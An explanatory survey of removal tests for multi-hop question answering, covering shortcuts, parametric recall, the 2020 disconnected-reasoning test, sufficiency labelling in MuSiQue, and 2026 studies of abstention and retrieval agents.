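# Multi-hop questions with the first document removed: whether language models still answer correctly, and what it shows

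## What the test is, and how a model can pass it

A multi-hop question requires linking facts from two or more documents. Researchers use such questions to test whether language models can combine separate pieces of text or only pick out an answer that lies in one of them. A simple check is to remove a document the answer is supposed to depend on and see whether the model still answers correctly. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed one such paragraph from the input for questions that three recent models had answered correctly. On a standard dataset, the answer stayed correct about three times in four. The model may, for example, have filled the gap from memory or never have needed the missing text. These explanations support quite different conclusions about whether it reasons in steps.

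### A museum, its founder and her birthplace

In an invented example, a model receives the question "What is the birthplace of the founder of the Aldern Museum?" and ten short documents. One contains the sentence "The Aldern Museum opened in 1911 around the private collection of its founder, Hanna Reiss." Another describes "Hanna Reiss (1868–1940), a botanist and collector born in Trieste." A reader using only the documents has to find the founder's name in the first document and then her birthplace, Trieste, in the second.

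Each fact in the chain is a hop. The first hop here is the founder's name, and the last hop, which contains the answer, is her birthplace. Reiss is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place, date or thing that the first hop supplies and the next hop depends on. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used the term for Thom Yorke in a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. Chains can be longer. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) works through a question about a battle at the birthplace of the performer of "III". A reader must first identify the performer (Stanton Moore), then find his birthplace, and then look for the date of the battle.

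A dataset's gold documents are the ones it marks as needed for the answer. The other eight documents in the museum example are distractors, which aren't needed. A removal test takes a gold document out of the context, meaning the text supplied with the question, and repeats the question. The first document is the most interesting one to remove because the answer, "Trieste", stays in the context, but nothing obvious connects it with the Aldern Museum. Removing the last document takes away the answer itself, which is a different and usually harder test. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) call the first version "Remove First" in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, and designed it to find out whether models reason over several hops or just guess.

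Models can also use parametric knowledge, which is what they learned in training rather than read in the prompt. The name refers to the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure the extent of this knowledge by asking questions closed-book, with no documents in the prompt.

Two figures describe the outcome of a removal test. Residual accuracy is the model's accuracy on all questions after the removal. The survival rate is its accuracy after the removal on only the questions it got right with all documents. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with all documents and 50 after the removal, and 48 of those 50 were among the original 80. Its residual accuracy is 50 percent and its survival rate is 48/80, or 60 percent. (The other two questions went from wrong to right, perhaps because the shorter context was less confusing.) Residual accuracy means little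 without the original accuracy, since a model that scores 50 percent after the removal may have dropped from 95 percent or not dropped at all.

### The questions researchers use

Three public datasets, all based on Wikipedia, supply most of the questions. Paid online workers wrote the roughly 113,000 questions in HotpotQA after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In the usual setting, the model gets the pair used to write the question (the gold paragraphs), shuffled among eight distractors that a search program picks for their similarity to the question.

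Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They made its 192,606 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which two or four are gold.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* by joining single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, to make shortcuts harder. The context is also longer, at 20 paragraphs.

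Some of these questions have no first hop to remove. The museum question has one because it is a bridge question, in which one document leads to the other. A comparison question, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", names both its subjects, so a reader can take the two documents in either order. Removing one document leaves the model with half the information for the comparison and two possible answers to choose from, which tests something else. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 HotpotQA questions by hand, 42 required a reader to identify a bridge entity before taking the second hop, and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 asked for something that fits several descriptions, which can also be checked in any order.

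About half of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are plain bridge questions, about 30 percent are comparisons, and the remaining fifth combine the two. For example, "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" has two first hops, one for each film. MuSiQue consists entirely of linked questions, but a few of its chains also start in two places. In one, the reader must work out separately that "McDonaldization" refers to McDonald's and that Horndean is in England before looking up when the first McDonald's opened there. When a question has two starting points, the experimenter partly decides which document counts as the first.

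### Five routes to the right answer

Suppose the document about the museum is gone and the model still answers "Trieste". At least five routes lead there.

| Route | In the museum example | Does the model chain facts through Reiss? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled link | The model remembers from training that Reiss founded the museum, then reads her birthplace in the second document | Yes, with the first hop from memory |
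| Recalled answer | The model remembers that the museum's founder came from Trieste, and needs neither document | Perhaps, but out of sight |
| Shortcut | Trieste is the only birthplace left in the context, and the model picks it | No |
| Duplicate fact | Another document also mentions that Reiss founded the museum | Yes, entirely from the documents |
| Lucky guess | The context contains several birthplaces, and the model happens to pick the right one | No |

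Readers of these experiments most easily misjudge the case where a model recalls the missing link from memory. A model that already knows who founded the museum, and looks up only her birthplace, has still reasoned in two steps, just as a person would have. If the prompt told the model to use only the documents, it has ignored that instruction, and Huang and colleagues found that models do fall back on parametric knowledge despite such an instruction. That is a failure to stick to the sources, which is different from failing to connect the two steps.

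A model that recalls the answer from memory does not need the documents at all. This is more likely on some datasets than on others. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on multi-hop search, reports that Google's Gemini scored surprisingly well on HotpotQA with no context and much worse on MuSiQue. The paper's explanation is that models have absorbed many of HotpotQA's answers because the dataset circulates widely and rests on general Wikipedia knowledge. However, a closed-book score does not show how a model reaches those answers, because the output is the same whether the model internally connects the museum to Reiss and Reiss to Trieste or directly associates the museum with Trieste.

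Shortcuts are the longest-documented way for a model to pass the test. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn first that the animal is the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, and it contains a former name, so the reader hardly needs to know which animal the reserve protects.

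The same researchers in effect ran a removal test on people. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions from HotpotQA with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other gold paragraph. They scored 82 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100. A different group, given all ten paragraphs, scored 87. To see why the scores were so close, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. In 35, the distractors were too weak, mostly because only one paragraph contained anything of the type the question asked for. Readers could answer another 26 using only part of the question. For example, one asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds two further descriptions of him, which are unnecessary because the company had one founder. Eight more were single-hop questions,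 and four had faulty answers. Some of the students may have already known an answer, but that would not affect the researchers' count of question types.

Better distractors only partly prevent a model from answering without connecting paragraphs. Min and colleagues tested a program that reads each paragraph separately. When they replaced the distractors with paragraphs chosen to mislead it, its score fell from 67 to 47. After retraining on such distractors, the program scored 60, though it still had no way of connecting two paragraphs.

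Shortcuts are also likely to matter more in long chains, according to a probability argument by Trivedi and colleagues. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. If it can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*, then *r* does not depend on the length of the chain. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, working through every hop succeeds 81 percent of the time over two hops and 73 percent over three, but only 66 percent over four, which is worse than the shortcut's 70 percent. Real hops are not independent and these figures are only illustrative, but a model that answers a four-hop question correctly without the first document may just be able to answer the last hop without the earlier ones.

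A duplicate fact is a flaw in the test, since the experimenter has removed a document but not the information. The biography of Reiss might mention the museum she founded, or a distractor about another collector might mention it in passing. *CUE-R* (2026) includes a small experiment showing that one gold document can substitute for another. It covers 51 HotpotQA questions for which a search had retrieved at least two gold passages, and removes the first passage, the second and then both from the input of Qwen-3 8B, a small open model. For seven questions (13.7 percent), removing either passage alone did not change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. The model probably did not remember the final answers to those seven, because it failed once both passages were gone. Either passage was apparently enough, perhaps with some help from memory or from the wording of the question. The percentage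 is rough with only 51 questions, but the result is a reason not to treat a correct answer after one removal as proof that the model did without the evidence.

A model's chance of guessing correctly depends on how many answers are plausible. If three birthplaces remain in the context, a model choosing blindly among them is right a third of the time. Min and colleagues note that a single-hop model might do well by choosing randomly between two or three options of the right type, though they did not test this. Random guessing is right half the time on yes/no questions, so accuracy near 50 percent on them after the document is removed is no better than chance. These questions make up 31 percent of 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 6 of 100 answers that Yang and colleagues sampled from HotpotQA.

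A model can also combine these routes. For example, it might use a vague association between the Aldern Museum and the Adriatic to choose Trieste over two other birthplaces, which is partly memory and partly guesswork. Tao and colleagues illustrate three of the five routes (recall of the answer, evidence that the dataset does not mark, and surface cues). They therefore warn that a removal test measures whether the model still answers correctly, not whether it internally used the hop whose document was removed.

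### What the route means for someone relying on the answer

Many commercial chatbots and company search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The search can miss documents, especially the second document of a multi-hop question. For example, a search for "Aldern Museum" will find the page about the museum but may miss Reiss's biography. The first document can also be missing. If the collection has no page about the museum, a search for founders and birthplaces may still return the biography. The model then answers under conditions similar to the removal test, without the user knowing that a document is missing.

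If the model recalls the link, the user gets the right birthplace but a source that does not support it, because the biography mentions Reiss and Trieste but no museum. This is an inconvenience when the founder died in 1940. But if the question is about the hometown of a company's current chief executive, the remembered link may be out of date, and if it is about a firm's internal files, the model may have no link to recall. A shortcut is more dangerous because it works only while the search results contain a single candidate. If the biography of a second collector is added, the system may give her birthplace just as confidently. A duplicate fact does no harm, because an unexpected document fully supports the answer.

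Fluent answers with citations can still lack support in the cited passages, as *ProvenAI* (2026) notes. The paper describes a method for tracing answers to their sources, and asks whether removing a cited document changes what the model writes. An unchanged answer, however, might mean only that a second document contained the same fact.

The distinction also affects systems that decide for themselves when to stop searching. Kim and colleagues' system, Hi-Q, breaks a question into smaller ones only if the model fails to answer it from the passages found so far. It treats an answer as a sign that the passages are sufficient. Kim and colleagues instruct the model to answer from those passages, but Huang and colleagues saw models disregard a similar instruction, though those models were smaller and older. A model that supplied a missing fact from memory, or gave the only birthplace in the passages,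 would end the search too early.

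## The 2020 test that split the evidence in two

In 2019, before today's general-purpose chatbots existed, researchers usually trained a program on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions, and the program marked the answer to each question in the ten paragraphs supplied with it. A program trained this way can learn the quirks of one dataset. Three papers from that year reported that programs could answer many of the questions without combining information from different paragraphs.

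### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built their program on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The program read each paragraph separately and produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Its F1 of 67 was close to that of the best systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard at the time, which scored just under 70.

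Min and colleagues then cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word. The museum question would become "What is the birthplace of". The program's score fell, but only to 52. It scored 54 F1, close to chance, on comparison questions that need both documents, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The benchmark's weakness was therefore mostly in its bridge questions.

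More distractors did not fully solve the problem either. When the researchers gave the program 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search and made sure the two gold paragraphs were among them, it still scored 53.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a program that scored every sentence separately and only had to pick the one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57 percent of HotpotQA questions, against 5 percent for a random choice. One question asks for the city where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended route runs from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But the sentence with the answer already contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so it can be identified from its wording. Chen and Durrett note that their figure may be too high because picking a sentence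 is easier than answering.

### Matching words

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, checked 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA by hand and found this kind of overlap in 26. One of their examples asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics federation, gave the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. A reader should first work out that the father is Peter Schmeichel, but only one document mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so searching for those words finds the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without that step.

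To find out whether programs used such shortcuts, Jiang and Bansal added documents instead of removing them. They copied the document containing the answer, swapped the answer for a similar one, and replaced the names that tied the document to the rest of the chain. For a question about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked, the real document places Tata Consultancy Services in Mumbai. The fake describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", another Indian technology company, with headquarters in Delhi. A reader who has learned that Warrier worked for Tata can ignore the fake, but a program that only looks for "headquarters" now has two possible answers.

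Adding several such fakes to the context lowered a standard program's exact-match score (the share of its answers identical to the dataset's) from 42 to 27 percent. When the program got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, its answer came at least partly from a fake document 96 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the program had been matching words, because the fakes did not make the real answers any less correct. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the fakes and found none that contradicted the real answer. Training on similar fakes raised the score to 38 percent.

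### Two runs and one answer

Testing a program that cannot connect paragraphs lets us estimate how many questions can be answered without connecting them, but not how a more capable model answers them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted a test that would work on any model. They were looking for disconnected reasoning, their term for when a model combines outputs from separate parts of the evidence without using one part to interpret another.

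The example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact in the text dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A model can use the year to link the two facts and find the country, but it can also skip that step and name the only country in the text with an independence date.

The test has four steps, shown here with the museum question and invented confidence scores:

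1. Remove the document about the museum, ask the question, and record the answer and the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model answers "Trieste" with a confidence of 0.8.
2. Put that document back, remove the biography of Reiss, and ask again. Suppose the model now picks "Vienna" from a distractor, with a confidence of 0.3.
3. Keep the more confident answer, which is "Trieste".
4. If that answer is correct, count the question as disconnected.

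The model never sees the two gold documents together, so it cannot carry the name Reiss from one to the other. Comparing the confidence scores imitates a model that has all the documents but judges each one separately, and so must choose between "Trieste" and "Vienna" on confidence alone. The comparison also makes the test somewhat stricter than removing only the museum document. If the model had given "Vienna" a confidence of 0.9, the question would not count as disconnected, even though the model found "Trieste" without the museum document.

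In formal terms, let *C* be the context, *F* the set of supporting facts in it, and *A* the correct answer. Divide *F* into two groups, *F*₁ and *F*₂, which are not empty and do not overlap. The model gives answer *a*₁ when *F*₂ is missing from the context and *a*₂ when *F*₁ is missing, with confidence scores *s*(*a*₁) and *s*(*a*₂). The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if, for at least one such division,

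*A* = the answer in {*a*₁, *a*₂} with the higher *s*.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the same idea to a second task, in which the model must identify the supporting facts. They combined the facts from the two runs and checked whether the combined set matched *F*.

### Chains of three facts

A chain of *n* facts can be divided into two groups in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways, which is one way for two facts, three for three facts and seven for four. Trivedi and colleagues try every division and count the question as disconnected if any of them produces the right answer.

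Suppose the question is "How many people live in the birthplace of the founder of the Aldern Museum?" The chain now has a third document, which gives the population of Trieste. The distractors give the populations of several other cities, but Reiss's biography is the only biography in the context. A model could then skip the first hop, from the museum to its founder, and still link the other two facts by taking the birthplace from the biography and looking up the population of Trieste.

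| Division | What happens in the two runs | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Museum / biography and city | With only the museum document, the model cannot tell which city to choose. With the biography and the city document, it finds Trieste and then the population. | Yes |
| Biography / museum and city | With only the biography, it finds Trieste but no population for it. With the museum and city documents, it has several cities and no birthplace. | No |
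| City / museum and biography | With only the city document, it has several cities and no birthplace. With the museum document and the biography, it finds Trieste but no population for it. | No |

Only one of the three ways of splitting the evidence reveals that the model skipped a hop, assuming the model is not very confident in its wrong answers. An experimenter who tried just one of the other two would wrongly conclude that the model had used the whole chain.

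But more divisions also give a model more chances to be right by luck. If a model had a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly in each division, and the guesses were independent, it would be right at least once in seven divisions 52 percent of the time. The guesses would not be fully independent, but a high disconnected score on four-hop questions still needs more caution than one on two-hop questions. HotpotQA, which Trivedi and colleagues used in 2020, has only two gold paragraphs per question, so this problem did not affect their results.

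### 17.5 points out of 71.9

A model may pass the test on a question that it got wrong with all the documents. To avoid counting such cases, Trivedi and colleagues gave each question the lower of its original F1 score, *s*, and its F1 score in the test, *p*. The disconnected part of the model's score is the average of min(*s*, *p*) over all questions, and they credit the rest of the original score to linking facts. For example, a question with an original score of 100 and a test score of 40 adds 40 points to the disconnected part and 60 to the linked part. A question with an original score of 0 and a test score of 100 adds nothing to either.

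The main model in the experiment was XLNet, a language model from 2019, trained on HotpotQA. It scored 71.9 F1 with all ten paragraphs. By this measure, only 17.5 of those points came from linking facts. It could earn the other 54.4 points, or 76 percent of its score, without having both gold paragraphs at once.

They compared XLNet with a much simpler program, modeled on the one HotpotQA's creators published with the dataset. That program scored 60.2 overall, nearly 12 points below XLNet, but about the same as XLNet on the linked part. Almost all of XLNet's lead therefore came from questions it could answer without linking. When the models also had to identify the gold paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, and linking accounted for only 3 of them.

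The results barely changed when Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test after briefly training the models on 1 percent and then 5 percent of the cut-down examples. They added this training because XLNet had never seen contexts with a gold paragraph missing and might have behaved oddly for that reason.

They also tried the test on a model whose correct result they already knew. This was a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, much like Min and colleagues' program, and so could not link paragraphs. It scored 67.4 F1 on HotpotQA and, as expected, almost exactly the same in the test. Each run removes only one paragraph, so the model's highest-scoring paragraph is always present in at least one of the two runs, with the same score as before. The more confident of the two answers is therefore the one the model would have given with all ten paragraphs. The ordinary XLNet, which could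 compare paragraphs, scored only 4.5 points higher on the whole dataset.

This check shows that the test detects a model that cannot link facts, but the test might also flag a model that does link them. Such a model might connect two facts whenever it has both, and make a plausible guess only when one is missing. The 54.4 points therefore show what XLNet could score without linking facts, not how it answered when it had all the evidence. Some of those points also come from luck, since about a fifth of the HotpotQA questions used for such tests are comparison questions with two possible answers.

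Duplicate facts probably inflate the figure too. Trivedi and colleagues asked paid online workers whether a randomly chosen distractor could replace one of the gold paragraphs. It could in 2 of 115 questions, or 1.7 percent. Each question has eight distractors, so if each has a 1.7 percent chance of being a substitute, about 13 percent of questions have at least one.

### When the model already knows the missing fact

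Trivedi and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own test. They write that it will "unfairly penalize a model that uses implicitly known facts", even if the model connects those facts correctly. A model that recalls Reiss from memory and then reads her biography has taken both steps, but the test counts the question as disconnected because the model answered correctly with a gold document missing.

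This can lower a model's linked score even when its reasoning has not changed. Suppose a model always links facts correctly and knows the first fact for 60 percent of the questions. Without the first document, it would still answer those 60 percent correctly, and the test would count nearly all of them as disconnected. If the model then learned more first facts, its linked score would fall.

Answering from memory was probably a minor problem in 2020. When Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue a year later, they trained a model to answer HotpotQA questions without any documents, and it reached only 19.6 F1. Some of that score must have come from guessing on yes/no and comparison questions. Memory could still have had a larger effect when documents were provided, since a model may have learned who founded a museum but not where she was born. But Jiang and Bansal's fakes also suggest that memory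 mattered little and that the programs of the time seem to have mostly used shortcuts. A program that had memorized Warrier's employer would have been unlikely to choose a made-up company in Delhi, yet fakes of this kind accounted for nearly all of the new errors.

That argument no longer works for recent models. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked several of them HotpotQA questions closed-book. GPT-4o's answer matched the reference answer exactly on 41 percent of questions, and DeepSeek-V3's did on 39 percent. Both scores are higher than the 19.6 F1 from 2021, even though exact match is a stricter measure than F1 and these models had no special training for the task.

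Such a model probably knows an even larger share of the first facts. To answer a two-hop question closed-book by linking, it has to recall both facts. If it recalled each independently with the same probability, a closed-book score of 41 percent would mean that it knew about 64 percent of the first facts (0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41). This is a rough illustration, because some closed-book answers are guesses or direct associations. But it suggests that the 2020 test could label a large share of a modern model's correct answers as disconnected even if the model linked facts every time.

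Models that reason at length before answering make this worse. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, they recalled many facts that they could almost never recall with it off, even on single-hop questions. The gain came from better recall, not from taking more steps, so a reasoning model is more likely to know the fact that a missing document would have supplied.

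Choosing the questions more carefully helped for a while. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the candidate first-hop questions because a trained model could answer them without documents. They also discarded nearly three quarters of the candidate last-hop questions because, even with the bridge entity masked, a model could still find the answer or the paragraph containing it. They then trained a strong model on contexts with gold paragraphs missing, to see how much of each dataset it could answer without linking the hops. It scored 37.8 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

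But a filter for memory removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer from memory. In 2021, a model given only the questions scored 4.6 F1 on MuSiQue. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 27 percent of MuSiQue questions exactly right without documents.

Researchers still use the idea behind the 2020 test. *FactCG* (2025) adapts it to models that check claims against a document, and Tao and colleagues remove one hop at a time without combining the answers from separate runs. But to tell recall from a shortcut, an experimenter also has to find out whether the model knows the missing fact, which researchers did question by question in 2025. In their 2020 paper, Trivedi and colleagues suggested a different remedy, which is to ask the model whether the documents are sufficient as well as what the answer is. A model that connects facts should be better at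 noticing when one is missing.

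## Whether the model notices that a link is missing

A model may remember who founded the Aldern Museum and still be able to tell that none of the documents names her. Asking the model whether the documents are sufficient therefore separates what it has read from what it already knew, whereas the answer "Trieste" could come from either. Trivedi and colleagues call their version of this check the contrastive support sufficiency test.

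### Three versions of each question

The test uses three versions of each two-hop question, with a different document missing from each. For the museum question they would be:

| Missing document | Correct label | Answer required |
|---|---|---|
| The page about the museum | Insufficient | None |
| The biography of Reiss | Insufficient | None |
| A randomly chosen distractor | Sufficient | Trieste |

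All three versions contain nine documents. If the complete version kept all ten, a model could get the labels right by counting. The model gets its usual score for the answer only if it labels all three versions correctly. Otherwise it gets zero, as does any model that always replies "insufficient" or always "sufficient".

Longer chains need more versions, because any combination of facts short of the whole chain can be missing. A chain of *n* facts has 2^*n* − 1 versions, including the complete one, so three facts give seven versions and four give 15. To keep the lengths equal, the experimenter removes *n* − 1 documents from every version, taking out distractors when fewer than *n* − 1 facts are missing.

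A model that takes shortcuts should have trouble detecting a missing link. Suppose the date of the Cold War is missing from the context for the earlier question about India's independence. The model still finds India, and may then use a sentence about a different war, which started in 1950, as its other supporting fact. Since it never compares the years, it has no basis for calling the context insufficient.

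However, a program can pass without linking anything. It could look separately for a page about the museum and for a biography, and reply "sufficient" only when it finds both. Trivedi and colleagues' version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time worked similarly. It counted the paragraphs that seemed relevant and called the context sufficient if there were at least two. It scored 44.1 F1 on the new test, down from 67.4 on ordinary HotpotQA, so the test made shortcuts less effective but did not rule them out.

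To estimate how well a stronger model could score this way, the researchers trained the ordinary XLNet on contexts that never contained both gold paragraphs. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original task and 40.7 when it also had to judge whether the context was sufficient. The 59.8 is higher than the 54.4 in the earlier experiment because XLNet had now trained fully on the cut-down contexts. The sufficiency test also reduced the score XLNet could get without linking facts more than adding fake documents like those of Jiang and Bansal did. On a measure that included finding the supporting sentences, that score was 47 with the fake documents, 36 with the sufficiency test, and 33 with both.

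Some of the drop might come from the scoring, since a model that must get three labels right has three chances to make an error. Trivedi and colleagues checked this by making three copies of each question, removing a different distractor from each, and requiring correct answers on all three. Scores barely fell, but the copies were nearly identical, so this mainly rules out random errors.

Duplicate facts are another possible cause, because they make the "insufficient" label wrong. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that such cases would lower a person's score by about 6 points, while the models' exact-match scores fell by about 18.

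### Building questions that need every hop

The sufficiency test repairs a dataset that already has shortcuts, whereas Trivedi and colleagues tried to keep shortcuts out of MuSiQue from the start. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be combined with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", whose answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. They built longer chains by joining several such pairs.

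Most of the work went into deciding what to throw away:

| Step | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Drop single-hop questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly | Remove faulty questions, whose errors would add up in a chain |
| Drop first-hop questions that models could answer without documents | Prevent recall of the first fact |
| Hide the bridge entity in each last-hop question, and drop the question if models could still find the answer | Prevent shortcuts past the first hop |
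| Keep the single-hop questions, answers and paragraphs used for testing out of the training data | Prevent memorized answers |
| Take distractors from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions | Make the gold paragraphs harder to spot |

Hiding the bridge entity is the step most similar to a removal test. It would have discarded a HotpotQA question asking which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for, because the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel.

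Seventeen paid workers then wrote the final questions from the chains that remained. They also checked that both halves of each link referred to the same person or thing, and rejected 8 percent of the links.

MuSiQue tested several steps in building its dataset by leaving them out and scoring a program that answers from a single paragraph. The program scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on the finished MuSiQue dataset. Without the two filters for recall and shortcuts, it scored 59.2. That comparison is not exact, because a language model wrote the questions for the unfiltered version. With distractors drawn from all of Wikipedia, the program scored 41.7.

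Separating the training and test data mattered most. With an ordinary random split, the single-paragraph program scored 85.1, and a program that never saw the question scored 69.5, presumably because it had learned which paragraphs and answers tended to recur.

The filters were not perfect. When Trivedi and colleagues reran them with models trained on the finished dataset, 21 percent of the last-hop questions failed. These scores also come from 2021 models.

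### Answerable and unanswerable pairs

MuSiQue-Full, a second version of the dataset, pairs each question's original context with one that lacks the answer to a randomly chosen hop, which makes the question unanswerable. As in the 2020 test, a model receives its answer score only if it labels both contexts correctly.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a study that deletes single examples from language puzzles, points out that many collections of unanswerable questions lack an answerable version of each question. Without that version, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether a model declined because it noticed that information was missing or because the question was difficult.

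Trivedi and colleagues also removed more than one gold document where necessary, so that the answer to the chosen hop appeared nowhere in the context. This deals with most duplicate facts, but when the chosen hop is the first, it can also remove the final answer. Removing every mention of Hanna Reiss, for example, would mean taking out her biography as well as the museum page, and "Trieste" would probably go with it. MuSiQue-Full is therefore a good test of whether a model notices a gap, but it seldom reproduces the situation where the first document is gone and the final answer is still there.

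The single-paragraph program scored 35.7 F1 on the answerable questions in the test data and 2.3 on the pairs. Choosing each label at random would have got both labels in a pair right a quarter of the time and scored about 9. The program probably gave both items in most pairs the same label because it could not tell them apart. The best multi-hop program's score fell by about a third, from 52.3 to 34.8.

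One of the researchers checked 50 contexts by hand and agreed with the dataset's label on 45. If the other five labels were wrong and errors were independent, about 19 percent of pairs would contain at least one wrong label. Even a reader who judged every context correctly would then lose points, which matters more for a strong model than it did for the programs of 2021.

### What models do in 2026

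The programs of 2020 and 2021 had to learn from thousands of examples when to call a context insufficient. A user can simply give a chatbot permission to decline. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tested how three models respond to this permission, using 40 questions with four contexts each. For a question about the year of the Sichuan earthquake, the model gets one of the following:

- a passage that gives the year as 2008
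- the same passage among unrelated ones
- only the unrelated passages
- the real passage and a fake one that gives the year as 2010

The model should answer with a citation in the first two cases, abstain in the third and report a conflict in the fourth. Deswal used two prompts. With the plain one, the model was to answer from the documents but could abstain or report a conflict. With the other, it first had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

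| Model | Prompt | Abstained after removal | All four responses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Classify first | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 40 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 40 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

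With the plain prompt, every model abstained whenever the evidence was missing. The prompt that should have helped made Qwen much worse, mostly because Qwen reported conflicts that didn't exist, not because it started answering from memory. On the earthquake question, it gave the right year with the passage and reported a conflict without it. A test that recorded only whether the model gave an answer would have counted that false report as a success.

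However, the perfect scores are weak evidence about whether models notice a missing link. Deswal took the questions from SQuAD, a single-hop dataset, so removing the evidence removes the answer and leaves only unrelated text. This is much easier to notice than a missing museum page when the founder's biography is still there. The sample is also small, so a model that failed to abstain 7 percent of the time would still get 40 out of 40 in about one run in 18.

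Partial evidence is harder to recognize as insufficient. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) made four contexts for each of 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue: unrelated text, text that lacked a bridge fact or another necessary detail, sufficient evidence, and more than sufficient evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, to abstain on the first two and answer on the others. They then tested it on separate questions with insufficient evidence.

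The trained model gave unsupported answers to 9.5 percent of these questions. A copy trained only on answerable questions did so 77.8 percent of the time. That copy had never seen an example of abstaining, so the large gap is unsurprising. A simpler training method that used the same incomplete contexts brought the rate down to 10.1 percent, which suggests that the examples mattered more than the method. The trained model did worst on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 18 percent. Sato and colleagues attribute this to contexts that mention the right people or things but lack the bridge fact, as in the museum example.

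This caution also made the model worse at ordinary answerable questions. The model abstained on 23 percent of them, and its F1 was 58.4, compared with 66.0 for the copy that never abstained. The experiment used one model and one training run, and a program judged whether the answers had support.

### Agents whose evidence disappears

In many current systems, the model is an agent that chooses its own searches and what to read before it answers. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train such agents. Its method returns to a point where the agent made a decision, tries another action, and lets the agent finish after each action. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how useful the original decision was.

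To see whether the trained agents relied on their evidence, the researchers edited it and asked again. In one set of edits, they deleted necessary evidence from 300 questions. They counted a response as correct if the agent said the evidence was insufficient or found another supported route to the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times with each method, giving 2,400 responses per method. Agents trained on the final result alone, with penalties for unsupported claims, were correct 63.5 percent of the time. Two other methods that replay decisions reached 68.7 and 73.2 percent, and the researchers' own method reached 74.8 percent.

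The best method's 1.6-point lead over the next could easily be chance, given how much the results varied between training runs. The 11-point gap between the best and worst methods is less likely to be. The researchers also added irrelevant text to 300 questions, and all four methods kept the right answer at least 91 percent of the time, so the agents were not just reacting to any change in the documents. But even the best agents mishandled a quarter of the deletions.

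Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with a question much like the one about the Aldern Museum. One passage names Mara Lin as the founder of Cedar Museum, and another gives her birthplace as Bellhaven. Deleting the second passage removes the last hop, so the answer should no longer be available. One agent still answers "Bellhaven" and cites the first passage, while an agent trained with their method answers that her birthplace is missing. The names appear to be invented and the remaining passages do not mention Bellhaven, so neither memory nor a shortcut obviously explains the first agent's answer. The example is more useful for illustrating the scoring than as evidence of how agents fail.

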